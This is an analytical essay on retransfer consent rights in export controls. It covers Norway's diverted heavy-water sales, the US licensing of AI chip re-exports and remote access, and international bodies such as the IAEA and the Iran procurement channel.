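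Rohstoff Einfuhr gave Norway an end-user statement promising to use the water for peaceful research and not to re-export it to any country outside the NPT. It also supplied an import certificate from the German economics ministry, which required the company to bring the water into Germany or get German permission to send it anywhere else. Norway licensed an export to Frankfurt on the basis of these two documents.

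The certificate therefore gave Germany a right of consent, while Norway had only a company's promise. The 1978 supplier guidelines already called for the supplier's consent to retransfers of heavy water, but Milhollin mentions no such promise from the German government.

That December, a chartered Boeing 707 was on the tarmac in Oslo with the water on board when the pilot filed a new flight plan for Basel. The control tower approved it, although the transport documents specified Frankfurt. In Basel the plane took on 6.6 tonnes of cargo containing Soviet heavy water, then flew to Bombay via Dubai.

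Norsk Hydro says it knew nothing of the diversion until the press revealed it in April 1988, more than four years later. WordDisk's *Arild Aspøy* credits the journalist's series of articles in the newspaper VG. One of Hempel's managers reportedly told a German parliamentary committee that the company had given Norway the address of the state-owned Jülich research institute. Jülich never received the water and had no need for 15 tonnes of it, so a simple check there might have exposed the scheme much sooner.

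Norway opened a criminal investigation and asked Germany to do the same. Hempel's company replied that it had bought the goods in transit and sold them on in Switzerland. Germany closed the case at once, saying it had no evidence against this account and that its laws applied only if the water entered Germany. Milhollin objects that the certificate expressly covered goods that never reached Germany. That seems right, but Norway could not make Germany enforce a German certificate. A better clause would bind B's government once the goods leave A, and require it to confirm their arrival and investigate if they don't arrive.

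Hempel's company also evaded quantity limits. In 1985 a group of companies ordered Soviet heavy water in lots of 900, 950 and 700 kilograms, all below the one tonne at which Soviet and international controls began. A Soviet official later said that they had passed it all to a single company, which sent it to one country. Adding up each buyer's orders would not have caught this, because the buyers were nominally different, so a threshold needs to count everything that goes to the same end user.

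### Romania's broken promise

In the Romanian sale, Norway did have a consent right. Romania bought 12.5 tonnes of heavy water in 1986 and promised not to re-export it without Norway's permission, according to Aftenposten's *Norway's Heavy Water Scandals* (1988). The water was meant for nuclear power stations that Romania was still building, so Romania had no immediate use for it. In 1988, Romania denied press reports that it had sent the water to Israel, according to a news report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education.

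The evidence pointed to India instead. The Risk Report's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* states that Norway confronted India with official Romanian records of the diversion. The Romanian leader Nicolae Ceausescu had fallen from power in 1989, which may explain how Norway obtained the records. The Romanian and German consignments together total about 27.7 tonnes, though The Risk Report gives 26.5.

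In 1992 Norway's foreign minister asked the Indian prime minister where the heavy water was and proposed talks on its return. P. K. Iyengar, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, wrote back that India made plenty of heavy water and had a surplus of some 500 tonnes, according to an article from The Hindu reprinted by JPRS (1992), a US government service that monitored foreign media. But a surplus in 1992 is weak evidence that India had enough in the mid-1980s. India's own auditor put production from 1978 to 1986 at about 190 tonnes, and The Risk Report calculates that the country's four uninspected reactors needed 600 tonnes.

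Iyengar had a stronger point in asking why Norway, an NPT member, had sold the heavy water to Germany and Romania without IAEA safeguards. Inspectors who checked it regularly would have noticed that it was gone. Heavy water isn't nuclear material, so the IAEA's ordinary accounts for a country don't cover it, and Norway would have had to arrange the checks specially.

Norway announced in 1992 that it had no legal means to make India return the heavy water. India had made no promises to Norway about it. The promises had come from a German company and from a Romanian government that no longer existed, and neither still had the heavy water.

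### What each remedy needs

A supplier that discovers a broken promise has several possible remedies, and each depends on something outside the clause itself.

| Remedy | What A needs |
|---|---|
| Suspending supplies | B still wants something from A and can't easily buy it elsewhere |
| Demanding the items back | A claim against whoever holds them now, and some way to identify them |
| Ending cooperation | Willingness to lose the trade and any political benefits |
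| Prosecuting the company | Evidence, and help from the country where the company operates |
| Consulting other suppliers | Suppliers that share information and don't take over the lost business |

Suspension was of little use to Norway. A reactor needs new fuel regularly but keeps its heavy water for many years, so a customer that has filled its reactor may never need to buy more. Norsk Hydro was also producing very little heavy water by 1988. Canada had more influence over Romania, which needed about 900 tonnes of Canadian heavy water, according to the International Herald Tribune's *3 Scandals Oslo Must Put to Rest* (1988). To use that influence, Norway would have had to persuade Canada to risk its own sales over a Norwegian complaint.

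Suppliers have considered making suspension a standard response. NonPro Archive's *Pages 17-20 from FCO 177-1373* summarises comments on a draft report by a Nuclear Suppliers Group working group. The comments propose that suppliers could suspend exports after a violation of retransfer assurances until the recipient takes remedial measures, though they note that enforcement would be a challenge. A suspension on these terms gives B a reason to help find the goods, which permanently ending cooperation would remove.

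Norway had more success in getting heavy water back from Israel, where it had a direct claim. It had sold Israel 20 tonnes in 1959. According to *Norway's Nuclear Odyssey* (Forland, 1997), Israel guaranteed peaceful use and let Norway verify this, but inspectors could check the water only outside the reactor. In 1987 Israel refused Norway's request to account for the water to the IAEA (JTA, *Israel Rejects Request That It Clarify for the Iaea the Use It*, 1987). After a three-year dispute, Israel agreed in April 1990 to return 10.5 of the 21 tonnes it had received in all (Wisconsin Project, *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*).

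The return did not undo any use Israel had made of the water. The Wisconsin Project, a US group that campaigns against proliferation, argued that the plutonium made with the water, which Israel would not account for, mattered most. It also warned that Israel could present heavy water from other suppliers as Norway's. It suspected that some of this might be the Romanian consignment, but that was probably wrong, since the consignment seems to have gone to India. Still, any material without serial numbers is open to this kind of substitution. A right of return should cover nuclear material B has produced with the items, as section 123a requires of US agreements, and A needs records good enough to recognise a substitute.

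Norway also changed its own law. Its *Regulations Relating to the Export of Heavy Water* (1989) prohibit exports, with exceptions for peaceful research, medical uses and international cooperation involving Norway. They also bar Norwegians from brokering sales between foreign countries, though this would not have bound a German like Hempel. For orders above 10 kilograms of deuterium, the exporter must produce an import certificate from the receiving country "and/or" an officially certified end-user statement, as well as a declaration that nobody will re-export the water without Norwegian consent.

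The wording is ambiguous. It could mean that the declaration is always necessary, or that an import certificate, the document that failed in 1983, is enough by itself. The ban was less complete than many Norwegians believed. The Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid found exports worth almost 70 million kroner between 1988 and 2004.

### When suppliers refuse

According to Milhollin, India's first reactor at Madras stood idle for almost two years because India could not make enough heavy water to start it. The Soviet Union would supply some, but only under safeguards that would keep the reactor's plutonium out of bombs. Milhollin says India could have started the reactor at any time on those terms, but rather than accept them, it waited and then bought heavy water from Hempel.

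The condition therefore delayed the reactor but did not change India's policy. India later built up its own production and began to export, and the Risk Report describes an Indian agreement to sell 100 tonnes to South Korea. Something similar may have happened with enrichment. In 1992 Iyengar said that the United States and France were reluctant to keep helping with India's research on enriched uranium, and that India was developing the capability itself. A refusal is most useful if B can't make the item, but it also gives B a reason to learn how.

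In a second case, the recipient had less choice. In the late 1980s the United States stopped supplying highly enriched uranium for a research reactor in Romania because Romania might have diverted it to weapons. The reactor shut down from 1989 to 1991, and its operators then converted it, according to FAS's *Romania Special Weapons*. Romania's secret weapons programme ended after Ceausescu's overthrow, so its end can't be credited to the fuel cut-off. But the cut-off did stop one reactor from using the most dangerous type of fuel.

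Both cases concern refusals to supply, rather than refusals to let B retransfer something it already had. The mechanism is similar, because A withholds something B needs until B accepts A's terms. But refusing a retransfer leaves the material in B, where it may pile up. If the material is spent fuel, B has to store it, and A has to consider whether it is safer there than in C. The supplier may be the one to give way, as the United States did when it replaced its reviews of individual Japanese shipments with advance consent.

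A government may also choose not to use its leverage. Gheorghe's study of the US-Romanian nuclear negotiations shows that senior US officials in the Nixon years suspected Ceausescu wanted to keep open the option of building a bomb, but supported nuclear assistance because Romania was helping to improve US relations with China.

Britain was even more relaxed about Norway's sale to Israel. Norway had earlier sold the 20 tonnes of heavy water to Britain and now bought it back, and the shipment left from Britain. Forland found that British officials knew the destination and did not insist on safeguards. One civil servant thought that insisting on them would be "somewhat overzealous", according to The Washington Times (2005). Ministers apparently never heard about the deal. A drafter might therefore require a minister, or at least a second department, to approve the most sensitive retransfers.

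### Do consent rights cost sales?

Exporters argue that strict conditions send buyers to less demanding suppliers. Israel's purchase of Norwegian heavy water is a clear example. Israel approached the United States and Norway at about the same time, and the Americans insisted on safeguards. Freytag's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway* reports that a Norwegian official wondered why Israel would pay twice the American price. Forland gives a wider gap for the mid-1950s, with Norwegian heavy water at $95 a pound and American at $28. Norway's exporters saw the sale as a possible breakthrough into the international market, so they had a commercial reason to accept weaker controls.

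But Israel was avoiding inspection, not a consent clause, and there was good reason to suspect that it wanted a bomb. Its willingness to pay extra is weak evidence of how an electricity company that wants reliable fuel would act. In 1955, by contrast, the Dutch gave up plans to build a second reactor with Norway and bought one from the United States, even though the United States was then the only country with methods for controlling what recipients did. They wanted the American reactor and its enriched fuel enough to accept the conditions.

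The industry study by Glasgow and colleagues makes the fullest case that US rules are a handicap in modern reactor sales. It combines several complaints that would need different solutions. One is about consent rights, and the others are about getting permission for the initial sale. Four US agencies share responsibility for granting that permission, while most of the other countries in the study have a single licensing agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually took a year or more to license a first export of a reactor, major components or fuel, and about nine months for later ones. The Energy Department took between six months and well over a year to authorise the sharing of nuclear technology.

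The United States could speed up its processing without giving up any consent rights, for example by setting deadlines and putting one agency in charge. The comparison may also overstate the difference in speed, because Glasgow and colleagues compare actual US processing times with the times that Russian, Japanese and South Korean law prescribe, and agencies in those countries may miss their deadlines too.

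Comparing suppliers could help separate the two effects. Japan and South Korea claim much the same consent rights as the United States but have simpler licensing systems. If they won orders that American companies lost, consent rights would be an unlikely explanation. If all three lost orders to Russia, whose terms are lighter, consent might be part of the reason, but so might price or financing. Glasgow and colleagues compare laws rather than sales, and their summary gives no figure for lost orders. Their evidence makes it plausible that consent rights matter to buyers, but it can't show how many sales suppliers lose because of them.

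Common terms among suppliers, the usual reply to exporters, work only if the important suppliers and transit countries take part. In 1981 the US embassy in Luxembourg persuaded the authorities there to stop a charter flight carrying Chinese uranium ore to Argentina, which had refused to promise peaceful use. Air France delivered the ore instead, according to British intelligence reports that Milhollin cites. France belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the group's guidelines cover members' own exports, and Air France was only carrying Chinese goods. After Switzerland changed its law, a shipment of Soviet heavy water that Hempel had planned to send through Basel in January 1986 went through Amsterdam instead.

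An agreement among suppliers to require the same consent rights will also not help American exporters if the real complaint is slow licensing. Each supplier still has to exercise its rights in a similar way, because a buyer may reasonably prefer a government that approves routine requests in a month to one that takes two years, even if their clauses are identical.

### How much do these cases reveal about deterrence?

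*Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, by Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, notes that diverted foreign supplies played a prominent role in known proliferation cases and that all of these cases were failures of export control. This is a good argument for fixing the controls, but it doesn't show that they usually fail, because buyers who never tried to cheat, or gave up early, would not appear in the record.

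Some successful diversions are missing from the record too. Journalists, not inspectors or export officials, uncovered the Oslo flight more than four years later. If VG had not pursued the story, the sale might still look like an ordinary export to Frankfurt. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the known cases, because the numbers of diversions and abandoned attempts are both unknown.

The smugglers' methods are better evidence that the rules had some effect. Hempel's company obtained a certificate under false pretences, someone removed the Soviet markings in Switzerland, and the companies that ordered Soviet water in 1985 kept each order just below the limit. None of this would have been worth the trouble if the controls had been meaningless. The controls probably raised the price and limited the business to people with unusual skills and connections, though no one can tell how many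 other buyers found evasion too difficult.

Suppliers could learn more about the effect of consent rights by recording withdrawn requests and informal inquiries that never become requests. If recipient B asks whether supplier A would approve a retransfer to C, hears that it probably would not, and drops the idea, the consent right has prevented the retransfer without a formal refusal, and a note in A's files may be the only evidence.

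## How the United States licenses the re-export of AI chips

Norway could not enforce the promises it had received about its heavy water. The United States depends much less on promises about AI chips, because it claims that its export law applies to a chip wherever it goes and whoever owns it. A dealer in Japan who wants to sell Nvidia chips to a buyer in Thailand may need a licence from Washington, whether or not the Japanese and Thai governments have agreed.

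### How the law follows a chip abroad

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, distinguish three kinds of transaction. An export takes an item out of the United States, and a re-export takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer leaves it in the same foreign country but changes who uses it or what they use it for. US law can therefore require a licence when a Malaysian data centre sells its servers to another company in Malaysia, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group's consent rule for dual-use goods does not cover resale within a country.

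Many AI chips never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, and manufacturers elsewhere in Asia build them into servers. The United States applies its controls to these chips through its foreign direct product rule, which treats a foreign-made chip as subject to US law if its manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. Practically every factory that can make advanced chips uses them. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it revised its controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

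The United States licenses re-exports of AI chips under a domestic statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In a nuclear cooperation agreement, the recipient government promises before the first delivery to ask for consent to onward transfers, and the supplier can hold it to that promise. The government of a country that receives chips may have made no such promise. The United States can therefore change its rules without negotiating, and it can claim authority over companies that have never dealt with an American seller. But if a dealer in the recipient country ignores the rules, that country may have no law against what the dealer did and no duty to help investigate.

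The United States then has to use other kinds of pressure. It can prosecute people who come within reach of its courts, and it can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts the company off from most American technology. It can also threaten the government concerned. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, BIS promises to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system.

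Allies have resisted such claims before. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its controls to equipment that European companies were making for a Soviet gas pipeline, some of it under American licences. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the controls within months. The United States has a stronger position in chips because its companies design the best ones, but its rules still work much better where the local government is willing to help.

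### From Japan to Thailand

Suppose it is December 2026 and the Japanese dealer wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a data-centre company in Thailand. The dealer first classifies the chips. The regulations rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall into the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a.

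Next the dealer checks the destination. Until 19 November 2026, a sale to Thailand normally needed no licence. BIS has since added Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil to the destinations that need one, because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. China and many other countries were already on the list. The dealer therefore needs a licence unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. If either does, the dealer only has to meet reporting requirements. If the buyer were in Germany, the destination alone would not make a licence necessary.

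The dealer also has to find out who owns the buyer. If the ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, the sale needs a licence wherever the buyer is, including in Germany. The buyer must not be on the Entity List or intend to use the chips for a prohibited military purpose.

Since November the dealer has also needed a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. If Chinese customers were going to rent all 1,000 chips, the dealer would need a licence even for a data centre in Germany. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so the dealer can't avoid the rule by not asking who the customers are.

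The dealer then applies to BIS through the same online system that American exporters use. This is full prior consent, because the dealer can't re-export the chips until BIS approves. The Thai buyer has to answer the same questions if it later sells the chips, even to another company in Thailand.

### A notice with a 25-day wait

For some less sensitive chips, BIS uses a procedure close to notice with objection. License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) lets a company send them without a licence to China, Macau or another embargoed destination, or to a company headquartered there, if the sender notifies BIS first. The exception does not override sanctions or the Entity List. It also excludes 3A090.a chips that manufacturers design or market for data centres, so an H200 can't qualify. It mainly covers powerful gaming and workstation chips and weaker data-centre chips.

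BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out the procedure. The exporter or re-exporter must file the notice at least 25 days before shipping and have a written purchase order before the goods leave. The notice must include the chip's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density (roughly, TPP per unit of silicon area) and documents showing how the manufacturer markets the chip. One notice can cover several shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to the quantity and value listed in the notice.

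BIS has 25 days to require the company to apply for a licence. If it has not done so by then, its tracking system issues either a confirmation number or an instruction to apply. Under a simple notice clause, by contrast, the goods can be transferred if A does not respond. A company whose notice never reached BIS would get no confirmation number, so it would know that something had gone wrong.

The 25-day clock also stops if the government runs out of funding, a catastrophe disrupts its services or the computer system fails for several days. Such a provision keeps the supplier from losing its right to object because its officials could not work. It can also cause long delays for the exporter, since the US government shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the notice period itself.

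The notice covers only the shipment into China or another embargoed destination. A companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), allows later transfers of the same kinds of chips within China without notice, as long as no other restriction applies. BIS therefore learns who the first Chinese buyer is but may not know who has the chips a year later. BIS separated the two exceptions in April 2024 in a Federal Register rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

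The contents list in BIS's *15 CFR Part 740* still included NAC in August 2026. The November rule probably left it in place, since that rule removed several licence exceptions that came from the January 2025 worldwide licensing rule, and NAC is older. But the January 2025 rule also revised NAC, and the November rule amends the same part of the regulations, so a company should check the current wording before relying on the exception.

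### Two years of changes

The requirements that the Japanese dealer faces are recent, and several earlier versions lasted only months.

| Date | Change | Effect on re-exports |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Licence requirement for the most powerful chips extends to the whole world |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule | Many destinations need no licence in practice |
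| January 2026 | BIS eases its policy on H200-class exports to China | None: BIS still presumes it will refuse re-exports to China |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS issues guidance on parent companies | Companies with Chinese parents need a licence anywhere abroad |
| July 2026 | BIS approves certain recipients in the United Arab Emirates | Approved recipients need no licence, others do |
| November 2026 | BIS issues the remote-access rule and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Five more countries need a licence, and so do large data centres serving Chinese companies |

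The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of certain closed AI models, which are the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

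For the next 18 months the printed regulations required licences that BIS did not expect companies to obtain. On 12 May 2026, GAO decided that the announcement was a "rule", which could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026)). GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything, so the decision probably changed little in practice, but it added to the confusion. On 14 July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026)).

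From November 2023, companies with headquarters or parent companies in China needed a licence for advanced chips even if they were located outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide provision. When BIS stopped enforcing that provision, companies asked whether the older requirement had gone too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that it still applied. The guidance adds that "bona fide" data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, but it does not define the term.

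The United States made all these changes without another country's consent, which let it respond quickly to new chips and new methods of evasion. But a company planning a data centre in Malaysia in early 2026 could not have known that it would need a licence by the end of the year. A nuclear buyer with a 30-year cooperation agreement has much more certainty.

### The H200 exception for China

The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), BIS used to presume it would refuse to let these chips go to China or Macau. It now considers each application on its merits, but only if the chips leave from the United States. Re-exports from other countries still face a presumption of refusal, as do exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. An H200 may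 therefore be easier to send to Beijing than to a Beijing company's office in Singapore.

The route seems to matter mainly because of money and testing. President Trump had announced that he would allow such sales in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue. The week BIS issued the rule, he imposed a 25 per cent duty on advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips, or a sample from each batch, before they leave. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China would avoid both the duty and the test. Kessler justified the sales more broadly in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying they would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem".

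An applicant must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and that the total TPP of the product it ships to China and Macau will not exceed half the total it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers and prevent prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

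If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user not named in the licence unless BIS agrees. US nuclear agreements have a similar clause on plutonium produced with American fuel. In both cases, the supplier claims a say over what the buyer makes with the goods. The condition on weights is much harder to enforce, because someone can copy them without removing the original.

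### Approved buyers in the Gulf

The United States has come closest to a nuclear-style arrangement in its May 2025 technology cooperation deal with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to the White House's summary, the UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of US technology. The summary did not mention a duty to ask for American consent before each retransfer, but US law already required a licence for many of those transfers.

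BIS put part of the deal into effect on 10 July 2026 with the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule moves the UAE into a group of favoured countries, most of which could receive advanced chips without a licence at the time. But a shipment to the UAE needs a licence unless its final recipient and everyone who will use the chips are on an approved list, and the same condition applies to transfers within the country. BIS cites the UAE's commitment to effective export controls and has an export control officer there who works with the local authorities.

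The list, in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, covers three kinds of recipient:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- The Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

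Other companies can apply. The Secretary of Commerce should decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Few of the nuclear consent procedures set any such deadline.

For recipients on the list, this works much like advance consent. G42 can buy chips without waiting for a licence, but it needs one to sell them to an Emirati company that isn't on the list. If it sends them to a third country, the rules for that country apply. Approval also doesn't override the controls on particular users and uses. The November rule on data centres is one of those controls, so G42 would apparently need a licence to rent a large volume of computing power to Chinese companies.

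To stay on the list, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again. BIS does not explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve, but the purpose may be to bring them more firmly under American law. If so, it would address the main weakness of a unilateral rule, which is that the United States may be unable to enforce it against the company holding the goods.

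The United States has licensed chip exports to Saudi Arabia by approving sales to a particular company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised the Saudi company Humain and G42 to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Those conditions bind Humain, so if another Saudi company obtained the chips, Humain's licence would give the United States no claim against the Saudi government.

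### Smuggling

American prosecutors have brought several cases against people accused of sending chips to China without a licence. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Florida against four people. The indictment alleged that they had sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and had tried to send 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. It also alleged that shipments went through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors said the group had used a Tampa company that claimed to be a real-estate business but had never dealt in property.

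The following month the department made public a larger case in Texas. A businessman and his company had pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be around 5,000 chips. Like the brokers who sent heavy water to India, the smugglers had relied on false paperwork about the goods and their destination.

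Both cases involved people in the United States, where investigators could seize goods and make arrests. A foreign dealer who buys chips lawfully in one Asian country and resells them in another is much harder to prosecute, so court cases probably understate the share of smuggling that happens through re-exports. They also can't be used to estimate the total amount of smuggling.

Chinese companies may also have got access to American chips without moving them to China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, was suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. Even if the suspicion is correct, selling access may not have been illegal at the time.

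### Renting chips instead of buying them

A developer in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia, send its data there over the internet and download the finished model. This is not a retransfer, because the chips stay in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley (2026), traces the American position to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer even if it could not legally ship them to that customer.

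The gap mattered much less in 2009, when nobody trained AI models on tens of thousands of chips. By 2026, a Chinese developer could rent a legal chip and get most of the benefit of having a smuggled one.

The November rule narrows the gap without classifying remote access as an export. It still controls the hardware, but whether a licence is needed depends on who will use the computing power. A company that ships chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if it knows the centre will exceed the 12 million TPP limit for customers from China or the other embargoed destinations. If a data centre starts serving such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get the licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale.

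BIS also removed an exemption for foreign-made equipment. US export law normally doesn't cover foreign products that contain only a small amount of American content. Under the new rule, a server containing a covered American chip needs a licence for this use, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

Data centres that were already serving such customers on this scale must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides case by case. Morrison Foerster calls some of its assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", which is understandable because BIS had advised for years that its rules did not cover cloud computing.

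The 400 A100s in the Florida case had a combined TPP of about 2 million. Under the 12 million TPP limit, a Chinese company may be able to rent six times that much from one data centre without triggering the rule. BIS adds up the computing power at a single site and at "linked" data centres, which share work over a network. A customer that rented 700 H200s from each of several unconnected providers might therefore stay below the limit at each one, much as the companies ordering Soviet heavy water kept each order below one tonne. Splitting a large training run between unconnected sites is difficult, but a company could easily use them to run many copies of a finished model.

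The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. BIS considers these harmless, but the chips that run them can do other work. A data-centre operator usually knows more about how many chips a customer uses than about what the customer does with them. Chips inside the United States also seem to fall outside the new licence requirement, because nobody has exported them.

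In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Such a law could cover a Chinese customer's use of a chip even if no shipment or change of use required a licence. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

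Either approach is harder to enforce than a check on a shipment, because a data-centre operator has to work out who ultimately owns a customer that may have just registered a new company in Singapore. BIS requires operators to investigate direct and indirect ownership and relies on them to do so honestly, even though they would lose business if they found a Chinese parent. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster has urged companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

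## Whether an international body can block a transfer

The United States decides alone whether to allow a chip re-export, and only where its own law applies. An international body could apply one rule to every supplier, but few bodies have had the power to stop a transfer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not decide on exports collectively, and the IAEA cannot delay a shipment under its standard agreement. Three arrangements went further: the IAEA's older agreements, a channel that reviewed sales to Iran from 2016 to 2025, and CoCom, the committee through which Western governments limited exports to communist countries during the Cold War.

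| | IAEA's older agreements | Iran procurement channel | CoCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreement with the state that holds the material | Security Council resolution, binding on all UN members | Informal understanding |
| Who decides | The Agency | The parties to the Iran deal, then the Security Council | The member governments |
| Voting rule | None specified | Any party can block; the Council can overrule the parties only by resolution | Unanimity |
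| Deadline | None | Usually 20 to 30 working days, then 5 for the Council | 18 days, with extensions |
| What silence means | The material stays | The transfer goes ahead | The request stays pending while any member reserves its position |
| Record | Mostly confidential | 37 approved, 5 refused, 10 withdrawn | 4,609 approved and 101 refused in 1974–77 |

### The IAEA's older agreements

*The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), known as INFCIRC/66, sets out the IAEA's older rules. They bind a state only if it signs a safeguards agreement that incorporates them. States often signed because a supplier insisted on inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, still have agreements of this type.

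Under paragraph 28, B may not send safeguarded material abroad until the Agency "has satisfied itself" that at least one of four conditions holds:

- The material is going back to the state that originally supplied it.
- It is going abroad for processing, reprocessing, testing or research under an arrangement that the Agency has approved. The amount must be small, or, for spent fuel going to a reprocessing plant, the states involved must put substitute material under safeguards.
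- The Agency has arranged to safeguard the material in C.
- C will apply other safeguards that the Agency accepts as broadly consistent with its own. This option is not open for material supplied under an IAEA project.

If spent fuel goes abroad for reprocessing, the Agency can suspend safeguards on the plutonium in the fuel for up to six months. In exchange, it receives the right to inspect substitute uranium that is enriched to at least 90 per cent and contains as much uranium-235 by weight as the fuel contains plutonium.

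The condition that allows a return to the supplier apparently does not cover spent fuel that still contains plutonium formed under safeguards, so B would have to meet one of the other conditions to send that fuel back to A.

Paragraph 28 resembles prior consent in that B may not ship if the Agency does nothing. But the Agency has no discretionary veto. If C already has full-scope safeguards, the third condition should be easy to meet, and the Agency then has no ground to refuse. The Agency must judge whether the inspection arrangements are good enough, but it does not judge C's intentions.

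C may therefore have more influence over the shipment than the Agency does. If C has no safeguards agreement, it can usually make the shipment possible by accepting inspectors or prevent it by refusing them. The rule is similar to a passed-on assurance, except that an independent body checks the assurance before the material moves.

Paragraph 28 sets no deadline and does not say whether the Board has to vote. The Agency needs an explicit Board decision before it can ask a state to stop building or running a nuclear facility, but paragraph 28 does not require one, so officials can probably hold up a shipment themselves. B can ask for consultations and cite the principle that safeguards should not hamper its economic development, but neither guarantees an answer by a particular date.

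The rule also has a gap for small quantities. A state can ask the Agency to exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium from safeguards, and paragraph 28 covers only "safeguarded" material. On its face, the paragraph would let B export the exempted plutonium without satisfying any of the conditions. A drafter who exempts small amounts from inspection should make sure the transfer rule still covers them.

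Outsiders can't tell whether or how often the Agency has held up a shipment, because the rules generally forbid it to disclose what it learns through safeguards. If B shipped without waiting, the Agency could not stop the shipment, but it could suspend its assistance, demand the return of what it had supplied and report B to the Security Council.

### The procurement channel for Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which required every country to get the Council's approval before supplying Iran with most items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists. The requirement covered goods from any source, so a country that had imported a listed machine also needed approval to resell it to Iran.

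Companies could not apply themselves, so a government sent a proposal to the Council, which forwarded it to a working group of the parties to the deal, including Iran. The rules of the Joint Commission (2016), the deal's supervisory body, let the IAEA attend part of the meetings, but only as an observer. According to *Information on the Procurement Channel* (Procurement Working Group of the Joint Commission, 2017), the group had 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 with an extension, and could approve a proposal only by consensus. A single member could block a sale, but only by objecting before the deadline, because the deal itself counted members that had not objected as agreeing. Two members could then refer the case to the full Joint Commission, which had ten working days and also needed consensus to approve.

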